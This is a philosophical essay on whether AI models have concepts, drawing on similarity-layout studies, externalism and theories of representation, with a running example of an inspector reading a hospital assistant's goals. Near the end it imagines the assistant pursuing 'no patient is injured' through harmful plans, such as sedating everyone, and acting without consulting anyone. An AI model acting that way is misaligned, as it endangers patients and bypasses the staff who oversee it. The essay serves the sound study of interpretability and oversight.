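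*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, suggests comparing machines with other minds whose concepts scientists have had to infer, including infants, animals and patients with brain injuries. It claims that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal something we have overlooked in what we mean by "concept". The abstract gives no data, but if it is right, a test battery built around typical human mistakes could miss the mistakes that matter most in a machine.

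### Can a machine learn the role from text?

A set of questions can show that a model draws much the same inferences from a word as people do. Some philosophers deny that this would give the word a meaning, because a model trained only on text has never encountered the things the words refer to. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this argument in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable, listens to two people talking and learns to imitate them perfectly, but couldn't pick out a coconut.

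Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that reference matters less than this argument assumes. We understand "justice", "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion", although the last two refer to nothing. Their main example is "postage stamp". Stamps could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. We would recognise all of these as stamps, even though nobody has considered every possible stamp, because a stamp is roughly whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. So Piantadosi and Hill think meaning comes mainly from relations among concepts, and that these relations also help to determine what a concept refers to.

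They then argue that a model can learn such relations from text, because human reasoning produced the text and left traces in it, much as gravity leaves traces in the moon's path. They cite a result from dynamical systems that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one of them. Text might likewise be a limited record of thought that still preserves much of its structure.

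The analogy has a limit that they don't discuss. The Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, have three variables, x, y and z, and stay the same if x and y both change sign. So a record of z alone, however long, can't show which of two mirror-image states the system was in. Similarly, if two concepts would have led people to write exactly the same text, no amount of text could show a learner which one the writers had.

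Some critics accept the theory but doubt the evidence. Piantadosi and Hill rely heavily on findings that the layout of words inside a model resembles human similarity judgments. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual-role theories traditionally require more than similarity, namely sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) doubts that the theory applies to language models at all, because their processing doesn't resemble the inferences it describes. One reason to test a model on a battery of inferences is that the results would be more direct evidence than similarity.

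Others argue that a model trained on text learns the role a word plays in conversation, and little about the thing the word refers to. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the patterns that models learn "shadows of meaningful human language use". People's concepts get their roles partly from seeing and handling things and from being corrected, and a model that draws the same inferences may still lack what makes them inferences about injuries. In the hospital case, a model might come to treat being injured and being described as injured as the same thing, because every particular injury in a text is one that somebody wrote about.

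But people also write about injuries that went unrecorded. Novels have characters who hide their wounds, and medical journals estimate how many falls nobody reports. A model could learn from these that a patient can be injured without any record of it, which is the link that separates INJURED from RECORDED AS INJURED. Text can therefore teach much of the inferential part of the role. The input and action links are harder to get from text alone, and Piantadosi and Hill agree that perception and agency like ours may lead to the richest understanding.

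They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. This position is more moderate than the title of their paper suggests. An inspector might therefore accept that a machine has JUSTICE on the strength of its inferences alone. She has more reason to insist on reference for INJURED, since she wants to know whether the assistant's judgments are about the patients themselves.

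## Does a similar layout of concepts show that the concepts are the same?

Piantadosi and Hill took the layout of words inside a language model as evidence that the model had learned what the words mean. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that a concept is its place among other concepts, so two thinkers share INJURED if, for both of them, it lies near WOUNDED, further from ILL and much further from PUNCTUAL.

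### Concepts as places in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland called his version of this idea state-space semantics. He started from the claim that brains represent things by patterns of activity across many neurons. Each pattern is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, just as a layer's activations h(x) are a point in a space of *d* dimensions. One of his examples was a small network trained to tell the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks. The network's activations for mine echoes fell in one region of its space, and those for rock echoes fell in another. Churchland thought concepts in brains were regions of this kind.

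Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, described concepts as regions in *conceptual spaces*, whose dimensions are qualities such as the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour. He proposed that a natural concept covers a convex region, meaning that anything between two members is also a member, as any shade between two shades of red is red. Someone who remembers one typical example of each category and assigns each new thing to the nearest example will end up with convex regions. The theory therefore fits well with the findings on typicality.

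Both theories need a way to measure distance. Otsuka gives a common formula for the distance between two things a and b:

d(a, b) = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(b)|

Here xᵢ(a) is the value of a on dimension i, and the weight wᵢ is the importance of that dimension. Two people may have similar heights but different body weights, so we have to choose the dimensions before we can measure a distance. The choice matters a great deal for the hospital assistant. Suppose each patient has two scores out of ten, one for damage to the body and one for how much information the notes contain about that damage.

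| Patient | Damage | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, with a fracture that nobody wrote down | 8 | 0 |
| Beth, with a well-documented fracture | 8 | 9 |
| Carl, whose harmless fall fills three pages | 0 | 9 |

With a weight of 1 on damage and 0.1 on notes, Beth is 0.9 from Ann and 8 from Carl. With the weights reversed, she is 9 from Ann and 0.8 from Carl. A thinker with the first weights groups Beth with Ann because both have fractures, as INJURED does, while a thinker with the second groups her with Carl because both have thick files.

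### Fodor and Lepore's objection

To say that a concept has the same place in two spaces, we seem to have to know which axis of one corresponds to which axis of the other. But each axis stands for a property, such as damage to the body, so matching the axes means saying that both thinkers represent the same property. Fodor and Lepore object that the theory was supposed to explain this notion of sameness. The problem is worse if the axes are neurons, because no two brains have the same neurons and a network's units have no counterparts in a brain.

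Churchland replied that we can compare distances. Suppose one of two maps of the same country is upside down and uses miles instead of kilometres. We can find out whether the maps agree without lining them up, by measuring the distance between every pair of towns on each map and checking that towns far apart on one are far apart on the other. Churchland could point to experiments by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who trained networks to sort colours and gave different networks the same colours in different numerical codes. The distances between colours were very similar from one network to another.

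This answers the demand for matching axes. The weights are still built into the distances, but that is an advantage here. If one thinker puts more weight on the notes than another does, some of their distances will differ, and a comparison can detect that.

### How to compare two layouts

Neuroscientists turned this idea into a standard method, representational similarity analysis, to compare brain activity with models of it. To compare a person with a machine, a researcher takes these steps:

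1. Choose *n* items, such as pictures of objects, and present the same items to both.
2. Build a table of *n* rows and *n* columns for each of them, with the similarity of items i and j in row i, column j. For people, the similarity can come from ratings, or from showing three items, asking which is the odd one out, and counting how often the other two stay together. A machine can do the same task. The researcher can also use its activations directly and take the cosine of the angle between h(i) and h(j), which is 1 if the two point the same way.
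3. List the n(n − 1)/2 different pairs and compute the correlation between the two tables over those pairs.
4. Correct for noise. If r is the correlation between the tables, and m and p are the correlations between two halves of the machine's data and two halves of the people's, the corrected score is r / √(m · p).

With r = 0.60, m = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the corrected score is about 0.71. The correction serves as the human ceiling, but it is the ceiling for a crowd, which is higher than the ceiling for individuals.

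Step 3 assumes that row 7 is the same item in both tables. Usually the researcher knows this because she showed the machine and the humans the same picture. She could also try to match the rows without that knowledge, by pairing them in every possible order and keeping the order in which the tables agree best. For 48 items there are about 10⁶¹ orders, so in practice an algorithm has to search for a good one. A successful match would be impressive evidence, because nobody would have told the algorithm which concept was which.

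### Everyday objects

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, made such a comparison with 1,854 everyday objects. They had 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people about which of three objects was the odd one out. They gave the same triplets to ChatGPT-3.5 as written descriptions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as pictures.

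There are 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the choices covered less than half a percent of them. To fill the gaps, the researchers gave each object a list of 66 numbers, none of them negative, and adjusted the numbers until they predicted the choices. Among objects i, j and k, the predicted chance that i and j stay together is

exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)],

where xᵢ is the list for object i. They did this separately for the people and for each model.

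| | People | Gemini Pro Vision | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices that the 66 numbers predict (chance: 33%) | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Best possible prediction, given how often choices vary | 67.2% | 73.8% | 65.1% |
| Objects nearest to the centre of their own category (chance: about 10%) | 87.1% | 78.3% | 83.4% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | | 42 of 66 | 31 of 66 |

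In the first two rows, Gemini's numbers reach 85.9% of the best possible prediction of Gemini's own choices (63.4 divided by 73.8), so the figure doesn't measure agreement with people. The evidence for a shared layout comes from the last two rows. All three sets of numbers group objects into familiar categories, and many of the dimensions are recognisably the same, including ones for animals, food and vehicles.

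The human numbers also had dimensions for white, red and black that the models lacked, while the models split food and animals more finely, with separate dimensions for vegetables, frozen treats and livestock. Given the same triplet, people might choose by redness and ChatGPT-3.5 by whether the objects were protective. This fits *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The difference may also be partly due to the descriptions ChatGPT-3.5 received, which were dictionary-style definitions that often had no reason to mention colour. Du and colleagues found that descriptions of the particular picture brought the model's choices closer to people's.

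They also compared two ways of obtaining a layout from one model, Qwen2-VL, an open model that takes both images and text. The layout computed from its odd-one-out choices correlated with the human layout at 0.70, while the layout computed from its activations correlated with the human layout at only 0.42. The model's two layouts correlated with each other at 0.38, so its choices resembled people's choices more than they resembled its own activations. This may be partly because the activations came from the part of the model that processes images, before the part that answers questions. Still, an inspector who reports that the model's layout matches ours has to say which layout she means, because a goal might depend on either.

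Agreement can also be much weaker within a narrow domain. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, a conference abstract, GPT-4o and people made the same odd-one-out choice among 32 samples of materials only 47% of the time, where chance is 33%. High agreement is easier to reach on a set of objects that ranges from almonds to satellites, because telling a sofa from a parrot is easier than comparing fabrics.

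### Categories and their typical members

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined the broad layout of concepts separately from the detail. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from the classic studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, and extracted activations for the items from more than 40 language models. They then used an algorithm to cluster the items by each model's activations, without using the human categories. They scored how well the clusters matched those categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers, and all of them beat chance. BERT, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

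The models matched people much less well on the detail. For each item, the researchers measured how close its word lay to the word for its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's typicality ratings. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. BERT's figure is about as high as the correlation between two individual people, but these ratings were group averages, which have a much higher ceiling, and the models fall far short of it. The results may still understate the match, because the distance between two words inside a network is only one way to measure typicality. Given Qwen's two layouts, asking the same models for ratings might give a different result.

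Shani and colleagues explain the gap by a trade-off between compression and detail. They score a way of sorting X items into clusters by adding two costs. One is the number of bits that a cluster label gives about which item it is,

log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ |C| log₂|C|,

where |C| is the size of each cluster. Eight items in two clusters of four cost 1 bit, and in four clusters of two they cost 2 bits. The other cost is the spread of the items around the centre of their cluster. The models' clusters had a lower total cost than the human categories at every number of clusters tested, and the researchers conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep a costlier arrangement that is more useful for reasoning.

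That conclusion may be right, but the comparison is biased towards it. The spread depends on distances in a space, human categories have no coordinates of their own, and the clustering algorithm chooses its clusters to make the spread small. Almost any human categories would therefore look inefficient by comparison. The typicality result doesn't depend on this comparison and is the stronger evidence that models and people differ within a category.

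### Do models converge on one layout?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis: as neural networks become more capable, their layouts of the same things become more alike, even if one network processes pictures and another text. Their explanation is that all the networks are approaching a single statistical model of the world. If they are right, there would be a standard layout to compare any new system with.

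Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence for the hypothesis came from the way researchers had measured similarity. Many similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions in a layer, even for networks whose activations are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so they are more likely to produce a high score by chance. Both effects raise the scores of larger models even if those models are no more alike.

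They corrected for this by shuffling the items in one model's table, which destroys any real correspondence, and repeating the entire analysis many times. If τ is a score that only 5% of the shuffled analyses exceed, and s is the score from the unshuffled data, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.30 with τ at 0.25 becomes about 0.07.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 pictures and their captions. Before calibration, a common measure of overall similarity correlated at 0.86 with how capable the language model was. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45 and the upward trend disappeared. They also listed each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many the two lists shared. Two unrelated models would share about 1%. This score still rose with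 capability after calibration, with a correlation near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, agree about distances but not that neighbourhoods are the limit. They connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that two models shared. This compares the overall structure of the layouts, and the agreement again grew with capability. When they also required the lengths of shared links to match, the agreement weakened and the growth flattened out. The flattening is more informative than the weakening, some of which their strictness setting makes inevitable. A shared link whose lengths differ by 10% counts as 0.91 of a match on their most tolerant setting and less than 0.0001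 on the middle one.

Neither result is about people. The models in these studies learned from text that people wrote and pictures that people took, so they could grow more alike by absorbing the same human record. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) does connect models to people, reporting that language models' representations converge on a structure that also predicts human judgements and brain activity. But two systems that had each learned about a ward only from its files could agree perfectly and still both miss what the files left out.

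### Up, down, left and right

Suppose that a robot has four concepts of direction, and that for both the robot and its owner the similarities are these:

| | UP | DOWN | LEFT | RIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DOWN | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LEFT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| RIGHT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

The four concepts form a square with opposites at opposite corners. If nobody has labelled the robot's concepts, the owner can try to identify them by matching the two layouts. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair up the concepts, and a pairing fits perfectly if it matches opposites with opposites. UP can go in any of the four places, which determines where DOWN goes. LEFT can then go in either of the two remaining places, which determines where RIGHT goes. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 perfect pairings, which are the four rotations and four reflections of the square.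 Only one of them is correct, and in six of them the owner labels the wrong concept UP.

Labels do not remove the problem. A robot could be normal except that the word "up" activates the concept DOWN and the word "down" activates UP. The table of similarities between its words would be exactly the one above, so its correlation with the owner's table would be 1, but the robot would go down the stairs when told to go up.

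### Larger and less regular sets

Adding more concepts helps if they break the symmetry. If we add SKY, with a similarity of 0.7 to UP, 0.2 to DOWN, and 0.3 to both LEFT and RIGHT, only two of the 120 pairings of five concepts fit perfectly, the correct one and the one that swaps LEFT with RIGHT. If we also add HANDWRITING, which is closer to RIGHT than to LEFT because most people write with their right hand, only the correct pairing out of 720 fits perfectly. Human concepts are a large and irregular set, so a perfect symmetry among all of them is unlikely.

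Near-symmetries are much more common, and they matter because similarity data are noisy. Suppose two of 48 concepts are so alike that their similarities to each of the other 46 differ by only 0.02, and every similarity in both tables has a random error of about 0.05. The pairing with those two concepts swapped would then fit better than the correct pairing about 30% of the time. With errors of 0.01, it would almost never fit better. Better measurement can therefore separate concepts that are merely close, but some of the variation in human judgements is real disagreement, which more data won't remove.

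INJURED and RECORDED AS INJURED are close in this way. The inspector can distinguish them by comparing each with well-chosen concepts. Both will be about equally similar to WOUND, PAIN and DOCTOR, but RECORDED AS INJURED should be closer than INJURED to CLERK and FORM, and further from UNNOTICED. A set of animals, food and vehicles would not help, however large it was.

### One concept among many

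A high overall score is weak evidence about any single concept, because a machine could have one and still lack a concept such as INJURED entirely. With 48 concepts there are 1,128 pairs, and each concept is in only 47 of them. If 47 concepts had identical places in the two layouts and the machine's similarities for the last one were random, with the same average and spread as the rest, the correlation would be about 1 − 2/48, or 0.96. With 1,854 concepts it would be 0.999.

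A high score is evidence that a machine and a person divide up a domain along similar broad lines. This makes it less likely that the machine's concepts are wholly alien, and gives the inspector some reason to expect that human words will be roughly useful. But she can learn little from the score about where a concept stops. Whether INJURED covers a hairline fracture, or a fall that left no record, barely affects how similar it is to ILL. She could give such cases rows of their own, as Shani and colleagues did with individual members of categories, but the layouts of models and people agreed least on those members.

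She would also have to know which of the assistant's concepts are CLERK and UNNOTICED before she could use them as landmarks. She could find out by matching more concepts, but those would need landmarks too. Or she could stand a clerk in front of a camera and record which pattern in the network becomes active, but then she would be identifying the concept by its connection to something outside the network, not by the layout.

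## Is a concept fixed by its causes and history outside the system?

An inspector who stands a clerk in front of a camera to find the assistant's concept CLERK relies on externalism, the view that what a concept is about depends partly on things outside the thinker. Philosophers came to accept this view largely because of two thought experiments from the 1970s, both about people.

### Water, elms and arthritis

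Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like water but isn't H2O. People there speak English and call it "water". In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the relevant chemistry, a man on Earth called Oscar has a double on Twin Earth with the same feelings and beliefs, and the same words running through his head. Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" nevertheless applied to H2O and his double's to XYZ. If a traveller had brought Oscar a glass of XYZ, he would have called it water and been wrong, although nobody could have shown it for decades.

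Oscar's body is mostly water, so his double can't be an exact copy. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. On Twin Earth the words "aluminum" and "molybdenum" are swapped, and people make their "aluminum" pans out of molybdenum. Only metallurgists can tell the two metals apart. Oscar isn't a metallurgist, so nothing in his head distinguishes them, yet his word "aluminum" applies to aluminum and his double's applies to molybdenum. Putnam also said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms because other speakers could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings and talk about gold, a few know how to test for it, and the rest rely on those few.

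Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, made the same kind of argument about thoughts. A man has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years and has many true beliefs about it. One day he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the man gives up the belief. Burge then imagines the same man in a community where people also use "arthritis" for various ailments outside the joints. His body, sensations and conversations are the same up to the moment he speaks to his doctor. In that community he has made no mistake, but he also has no beliefs about arthritis, because he has had nowhere to pick up the concept. His thoughts therefore differ between the two communities, although he is internally the same in both.

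Some philosophers reply that the first man has a private concept that covers thighs, and that he speaks the truth when he uses it. His reaction to the doctor counts against this, because the dictionary definition would have given him no reason to change his mind if he had been using a private concept. Most philosophers seem to have found such cases convincing. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told New Statesman (2025) that "We're all externalists now", but that is an exaggeration. Noam Chomsky, for example, is not an externalist.

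### Two identical networks

Identical networks are easier to imagine than exact doubles of people. Suppose two hospitals each train an assistant, using the same procedure and the same starting numbers, on files that happen to match letter for letter. Some patients in the files have the code INJ. At one hospital, a nurse enters INJ when she finds an injury. At the other, a clerk enters it when a family makes a claim. This coincidence would be extraordinary, but if it happened, the two trained networks would be identical in every number. An externalist can still say that a state in one network is about injuries and the matching state in the other is about claims. On this view, if each assistant acts to keep its state low, they have different goals.

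Philosophers express this by denying that content *supervenes* on what is inside the thinker. As *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* roughly defines the term, states of one type supervene on states of another if the first can't differ without some difference in the second. An interpretability test that uses only a network's internals is a calculation on the network's numbers, so it gives the same result for both assistants. If their concepts differ, no such test can establish which concept either assistant has. This includes tests that alter the internal states and observe the output, because the two networks would respond to every alteration in the same way.

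This matters less in practice than it may seem, because the inspector can ask who enters INJ and when. In real files, the surrounding text would usually show what the code means too, since a nurse who finds a wound also writes about dressing it, and the two networks would then differ. The inspector also still needs evidence from the internals, because an assistant with no internal state that responds to the code doesn't get either concept from it.

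An internalist could object that the twins share everything that matters for prediction, since they would recommend the same plan when given the same file. This is correct, and is why Block wanted an internal factor as well as reference. But the inspector also wants to know what happens on the wards when staff follow the assistant's recommendations, which lead to fewer injuries at one hospital and fewer families filing claims at the other.

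### Injuries or injury reports?

Externalism implies that a state's surroundings help determine what it is about, but it doesn't settle which part of them the state is about. A high score on the inspector's direction results from a wet floor, a fall, a broken wrist, a nurse's report and an entry in the log, each leading to the next. What makes the score about the wrist rather than the floor or the log entry?

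According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), philosophers of cognitive science largely agree on two ingredients for explaining what an internal state represents. One is a causal relation that carries information, as smoke carries information about fire. But smoke can't misrepresent fire, so this relation alone isn't enough for representation. The other is a history of selection or learning that gives a state a function. Cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it, so a cell that fires when there is no edge has made an error. Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan developed rival theories from these ingredients, though Fodor tried to do without history.

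Dretske started with an account of information (1981), in which a signal carries the information that something is F only if the probability that it is F, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is 1. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are injured, and the log has entries for 80 of them and, by mistake, for 4 uninjured patients. The score is high for exactly those 84. Given a high score, the probability of an entry is 1, but the probability of an injury is 80/84, or about 95%. So a high score carries the information that there is an entry, but not that there is an injury. The 20 injured patients without entries don't affect this result, because a signal can be reliable when it occurs even if it often fails to occur.

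If the clerks made no false entries, both probabilities would be 1 and the state would carry both pieces of information, so Dretske would need something else to choose between them. His definition also makes error impossible, because a state that guarantees an injury is never high without one. He first proposed that learning fixes the content, so mistakes can happen only afterwards. Later he appealed to function, proposing that a state represents what it indicated when learning recruited it to control behaviour. An inspector using this later theory would need to know what the direction indicated during training, and whether that was why training gave it control over the assistant's plans.

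Cows cause people to think COW, and so do some horses on dark nights, but only because the horses look like cows. If cows stopped causing the thought, horses would stop too. Better eyesight, however, would break the link with horses and leave the link with cows intact. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and he held that the thought is about cows because its links to other things depend on its link to cows.

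The inspector would ask whether the assistant's response to entries depends on its response to injuries. She could tell it that a clerk invented last month's entries and see whether the score falls for those patients. She could also have a nurse telephone to report an injury missing from the log and see whether the score rises. If the score follows the injuries in both cases, the entries look like the horses. If it follows the entries instead, they look like the cows.

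One difficulty is that the assistant learns of injuries only through reports, so if every report stopped, its link with injuries would break as well. The same is true of a nurse, whose thoughts about injuries depend on light and sound. Fodor replied that, for people, no particular sight or sound is essential, because evidence of a cow can take an open-ended variety of forms. This reply could also apply to an assistant that can use many kinds of evidence, but not to one that reads a single code. It is also unclear which changes count. A trained network with fixed weights may keep relying on the log despite the news about the clerk, but stop after further training, and it is not obvious from Fodor's condition whether the retrained network is the same thinker.

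**Millikan** argued that a signal's meaning depends on its function. A frog will snap at a small dark pellet as readily as at a fly. Its ancestors survived because enough of the things they snapped at were food. On her theory, the frog's signal means food, and the pellet makes it false. Because past successes determine the content, a signal can be wrong most of the time. Fodor objected that selection can't determine content this precisely. If every small dark moving thing in the pond had been a fly, a detector for small dark moving things would have fed the frogs just as well as a detector for flies.

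His objection applies directly to training. Suppose the log agrees with an independent examination of the patient on 9,900 of 10,000 training notes. Those notes favour INJURED and RECORDED AS INJURED equally. Only the other 100 favour one over the other, and which one they favour depends on the scoring rule. Scoring the assistant against the log would reward it for following false entries and ignoring unrecorded falls, while scoring it against the examination would reward the opposite. Without those 100 notes, a defender of Millikan would have to argue that one of the two properties explains the assistant's successes better.

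| | The state is about injuries if | What the inspector would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | it had the job of indicating injuries when learning put it to use | What a high score went with during training, including any false entries |
| Fodor | its other causes work only because injuries do | How the score changes when entries lose their connection with injuries |
| Millikan | it persisted because it went with injuries | The scoring rule, and the training cases where injuries and entries came apart |

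Biologists have to reconstruct most of a frog's history, but Beckmann and Queloz point out that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate the training histories of language models. An inspector with the developer's cooperation could therefore repeat the training with a corrected log. She would also have to check that the direction did something useful in training, because a state that is only a leftover has no function on Millikan's theory. Ravichander and colleagues found that networks can encode tense even when their task does not require it.

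### Can a network misapply a concept?

Beckmann and Queloz discuss this question using a well-known direction that researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The direction responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. Beckmann and Queloz hold that this match isn't enough to make the direction a representation of the bridge, because any system that learns to predict text will develop states that correlate with whatever produced the text. The Anthropic researchers also showed that the direction affected the model's behaviour, which concerns its causal role. When they set it to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

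Having the concept GOLDEN GATE BRIDGE also requires a difference between applying it correctly and incorrectly. Beckmann and Queloz describe two ways a network could meet this condition. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge the uses right or wrong, and people do judge what models write. Others require the network's internal state to have the function of representing the bridge. Here Beckmann and Queloz follow Coelho Mollo and Millière, who hold that training gives states functions because it is a form of selection.

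Outside judgement doesn't help the inspector much, because the judge has to supply the standard, and she would take hers from the label she chose. Function could give her a standard that doesn't depend on that label, but it is not obvious which function training gave the bridge direction. The model's basic training was to predict the next word, and the direction might have helped with that by tracking talk about the bridge rather than the bridge itself.

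The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that this difference is decisive. He held that GPT-3, a language model trained only to continue text, had a purely linguistic function and so could represent the words "skin" and "rash" but not skin or rashes. To the objection that GPT-3 could answer 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test, he replied that it could name the king before John without representing either king, because sentences that put Richard I before John are common. He thought a medical chatbot would be different because its job is to find out what is wrong with a patient. It succeeds if it is right about the rash, so its internal states can have the function of carrying information about rashes.

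Butlin treated language models and chatbots as two kinds of system. Developers have since built chatbots by training language models further, so one network may have both kinds of history. Butlin's test allows for this, since he counts a function if it guided how people made or modified the system. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer further training, can give a text-only model the relations to the world that representation requires.

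Training favours states that track the patient if raters check each answer against the patient, but it may favour states that track what the notes make plausible if raters instead read the same notes as the assistant. Giving the assistant cameras wouldn't be enough to settle the question, since Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained on recordings of everything people see, hear and do could still lack the right connection to the world.

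### Sharing a concept by using the word

Butlin thought that chatbots could share human concepts by using the same words as people. He drew on Putnam and Burge, for whom people share concepts with experts in this way, even when they understand those concepts badly. He was replying to the objection that a chatbot might be able to represent rashes but still not share the human concept RASH, since it has never seen or felt one. He examined three accounts of how using the same words lets people share concepts.

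On the first account, non-experts *defer*, meaning they are disposed to change how they use a word when experts correct them. Butlin imagines a chatbot that believes a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and so calls a user's marker-pen stain a tattoo. The user corrects it, and it stops applying the word to such marks. On another account, a thinker shares a concept by treating a word as guaranteed to refer to the same thing each time. For example, someone might hear of "prairie style" for the first time and start asking what it is. On the account Butlin takes from Fodor and Millikan, other people's reports work like instruments. A chatbot's internal symbol can track headaches because it becomes active when users say they have one. The tracking needn't be perfect, since people make mistakes about headaches too.

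Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) later made a stronger claim for language models in general. They argue that a model's words inherit their reference from the text it learned from, because that text has a history of meaningful use. A person's words can inherit their reference in the same way. In an example that *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* retells, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, when in fact Gödel did. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although it is the only thing she believes about him. The name "Peano" refers to him when she uses it because she got it from people who used it for him.

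Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but deny that inheriting a word is enough to refer with it. They cite Kripke's condition that a hearer must intend to use a name for the same thing as the person he heard it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he is no longer talking about the emperor. They think language models have no intentions of this kind, even unconscious ones. They also reject Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's proposal that a name refers to whatever is the main cause of the information a system associates with it. They object that a model has one vector for "Muhammad", so if most of its data about the name came from a famous boxer, the name would refer to the boxer even when the model gave another Muhammad his credit score.

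A model starts with the same vector each time it processes a word, but later layers change it according to the surrounding text, as Beckmann and Queloz explain with the two meanings of "bank". The vector it uses when discussing a credit score may therefore be quite different from the one it uses when discussing boxing, which makes the objection about vectors weaker than it seems. It is harder to settle whether the model has anything like an intention to defer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-technology researchers in a 2022 survey thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

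Other philosophers worry that inheritance makes reference too easy. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns against treating inherited reference as just a line from a model's output back through the data to a person and then to an object. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner say that belonging to a linguistic community should not be trivial, and call for experiments on whether models really defer. *Understanding AI* (2024) suggests that models join the community to the extent that people include them in their conversations.

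The inspector could run such an experiment by correcting the assistant's use of "injured", rightly in some cases and wrongly in others, and attributing each correction to a doctor, a billing clerk or a visitor. A system that defers to medical usage should follow the doctor and resist the others. One that follows the billing clerk may have a concept of a billing category. One that accepts every correction isn't deferring to experts. Millière and Buckner note that prompts can steer models into contradicting themselves from one session to the next. She should also check whether a correction lasts. Burge's patient will presumably remember what the doctor told him, but a model whose weights no longer change may lose the correction when the conversation ends.

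Deference also requires the community's usage to stay independent of the machine's. *Technohybridism* (2026) raises the question of how people's use of words changes once it includes model output. If AI assistants write most of the ward notes and staff learn from those notes what to call an injury, human usage could drift towards the machine's, and comparing the two would no longer show the original difference.

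### The right concept with a strange conception

Externalism makes concepts easy to share because it allows a thinker to have a concept despite a poor conception of it, meaning false or incomplete beliefs about what it covers. Burge later described a man who thinks that sofas are religious artefacts, and many externalists would still credit him with the concept SOFA. Butlin relied on this tolerance when he argued that a chatbot could have the concept HEADACHE without ever feeling pain. He noted that the chatbot would have excellent textbook knowledge of headaches but no experience of them, the reverse of the usual human ignorance. Some philosophers think that two thinkers don't share a concept if their conceptions differ too much, but they haven't agreed on a limit.

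This tolerance for false beliefs is a problem for someone trying to read a machine's goal. Suppose the assistant passes the inspector's deference test, so its word "injured" and the concept behind it apply to what doctors count as injuries. Nearly every injury in its training files came from a fall, and it has come to believe that patients who don't move can't be injured. It proposes to sedate everyone and keep them in bed. The inspector correctly describes its goal as "no patient is injured", but no nurse with that goal would propose this, because nurses know from their own bodies and from experience that people who lie still for weeks get sores and lose strength.

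A doctor tells the assistant that a pressure sore is an injury, and the assistant defers to the doctor and accepts this. It then proposes to wake and turn every patient every ten minutes. Each time, the doctor corrects one belief, but the next plan may rely on another that nobody has checked. Deferring about what counts as an injury also doesn't commit the assistant to deferring about plans, so it need not ask anyone before it acts.

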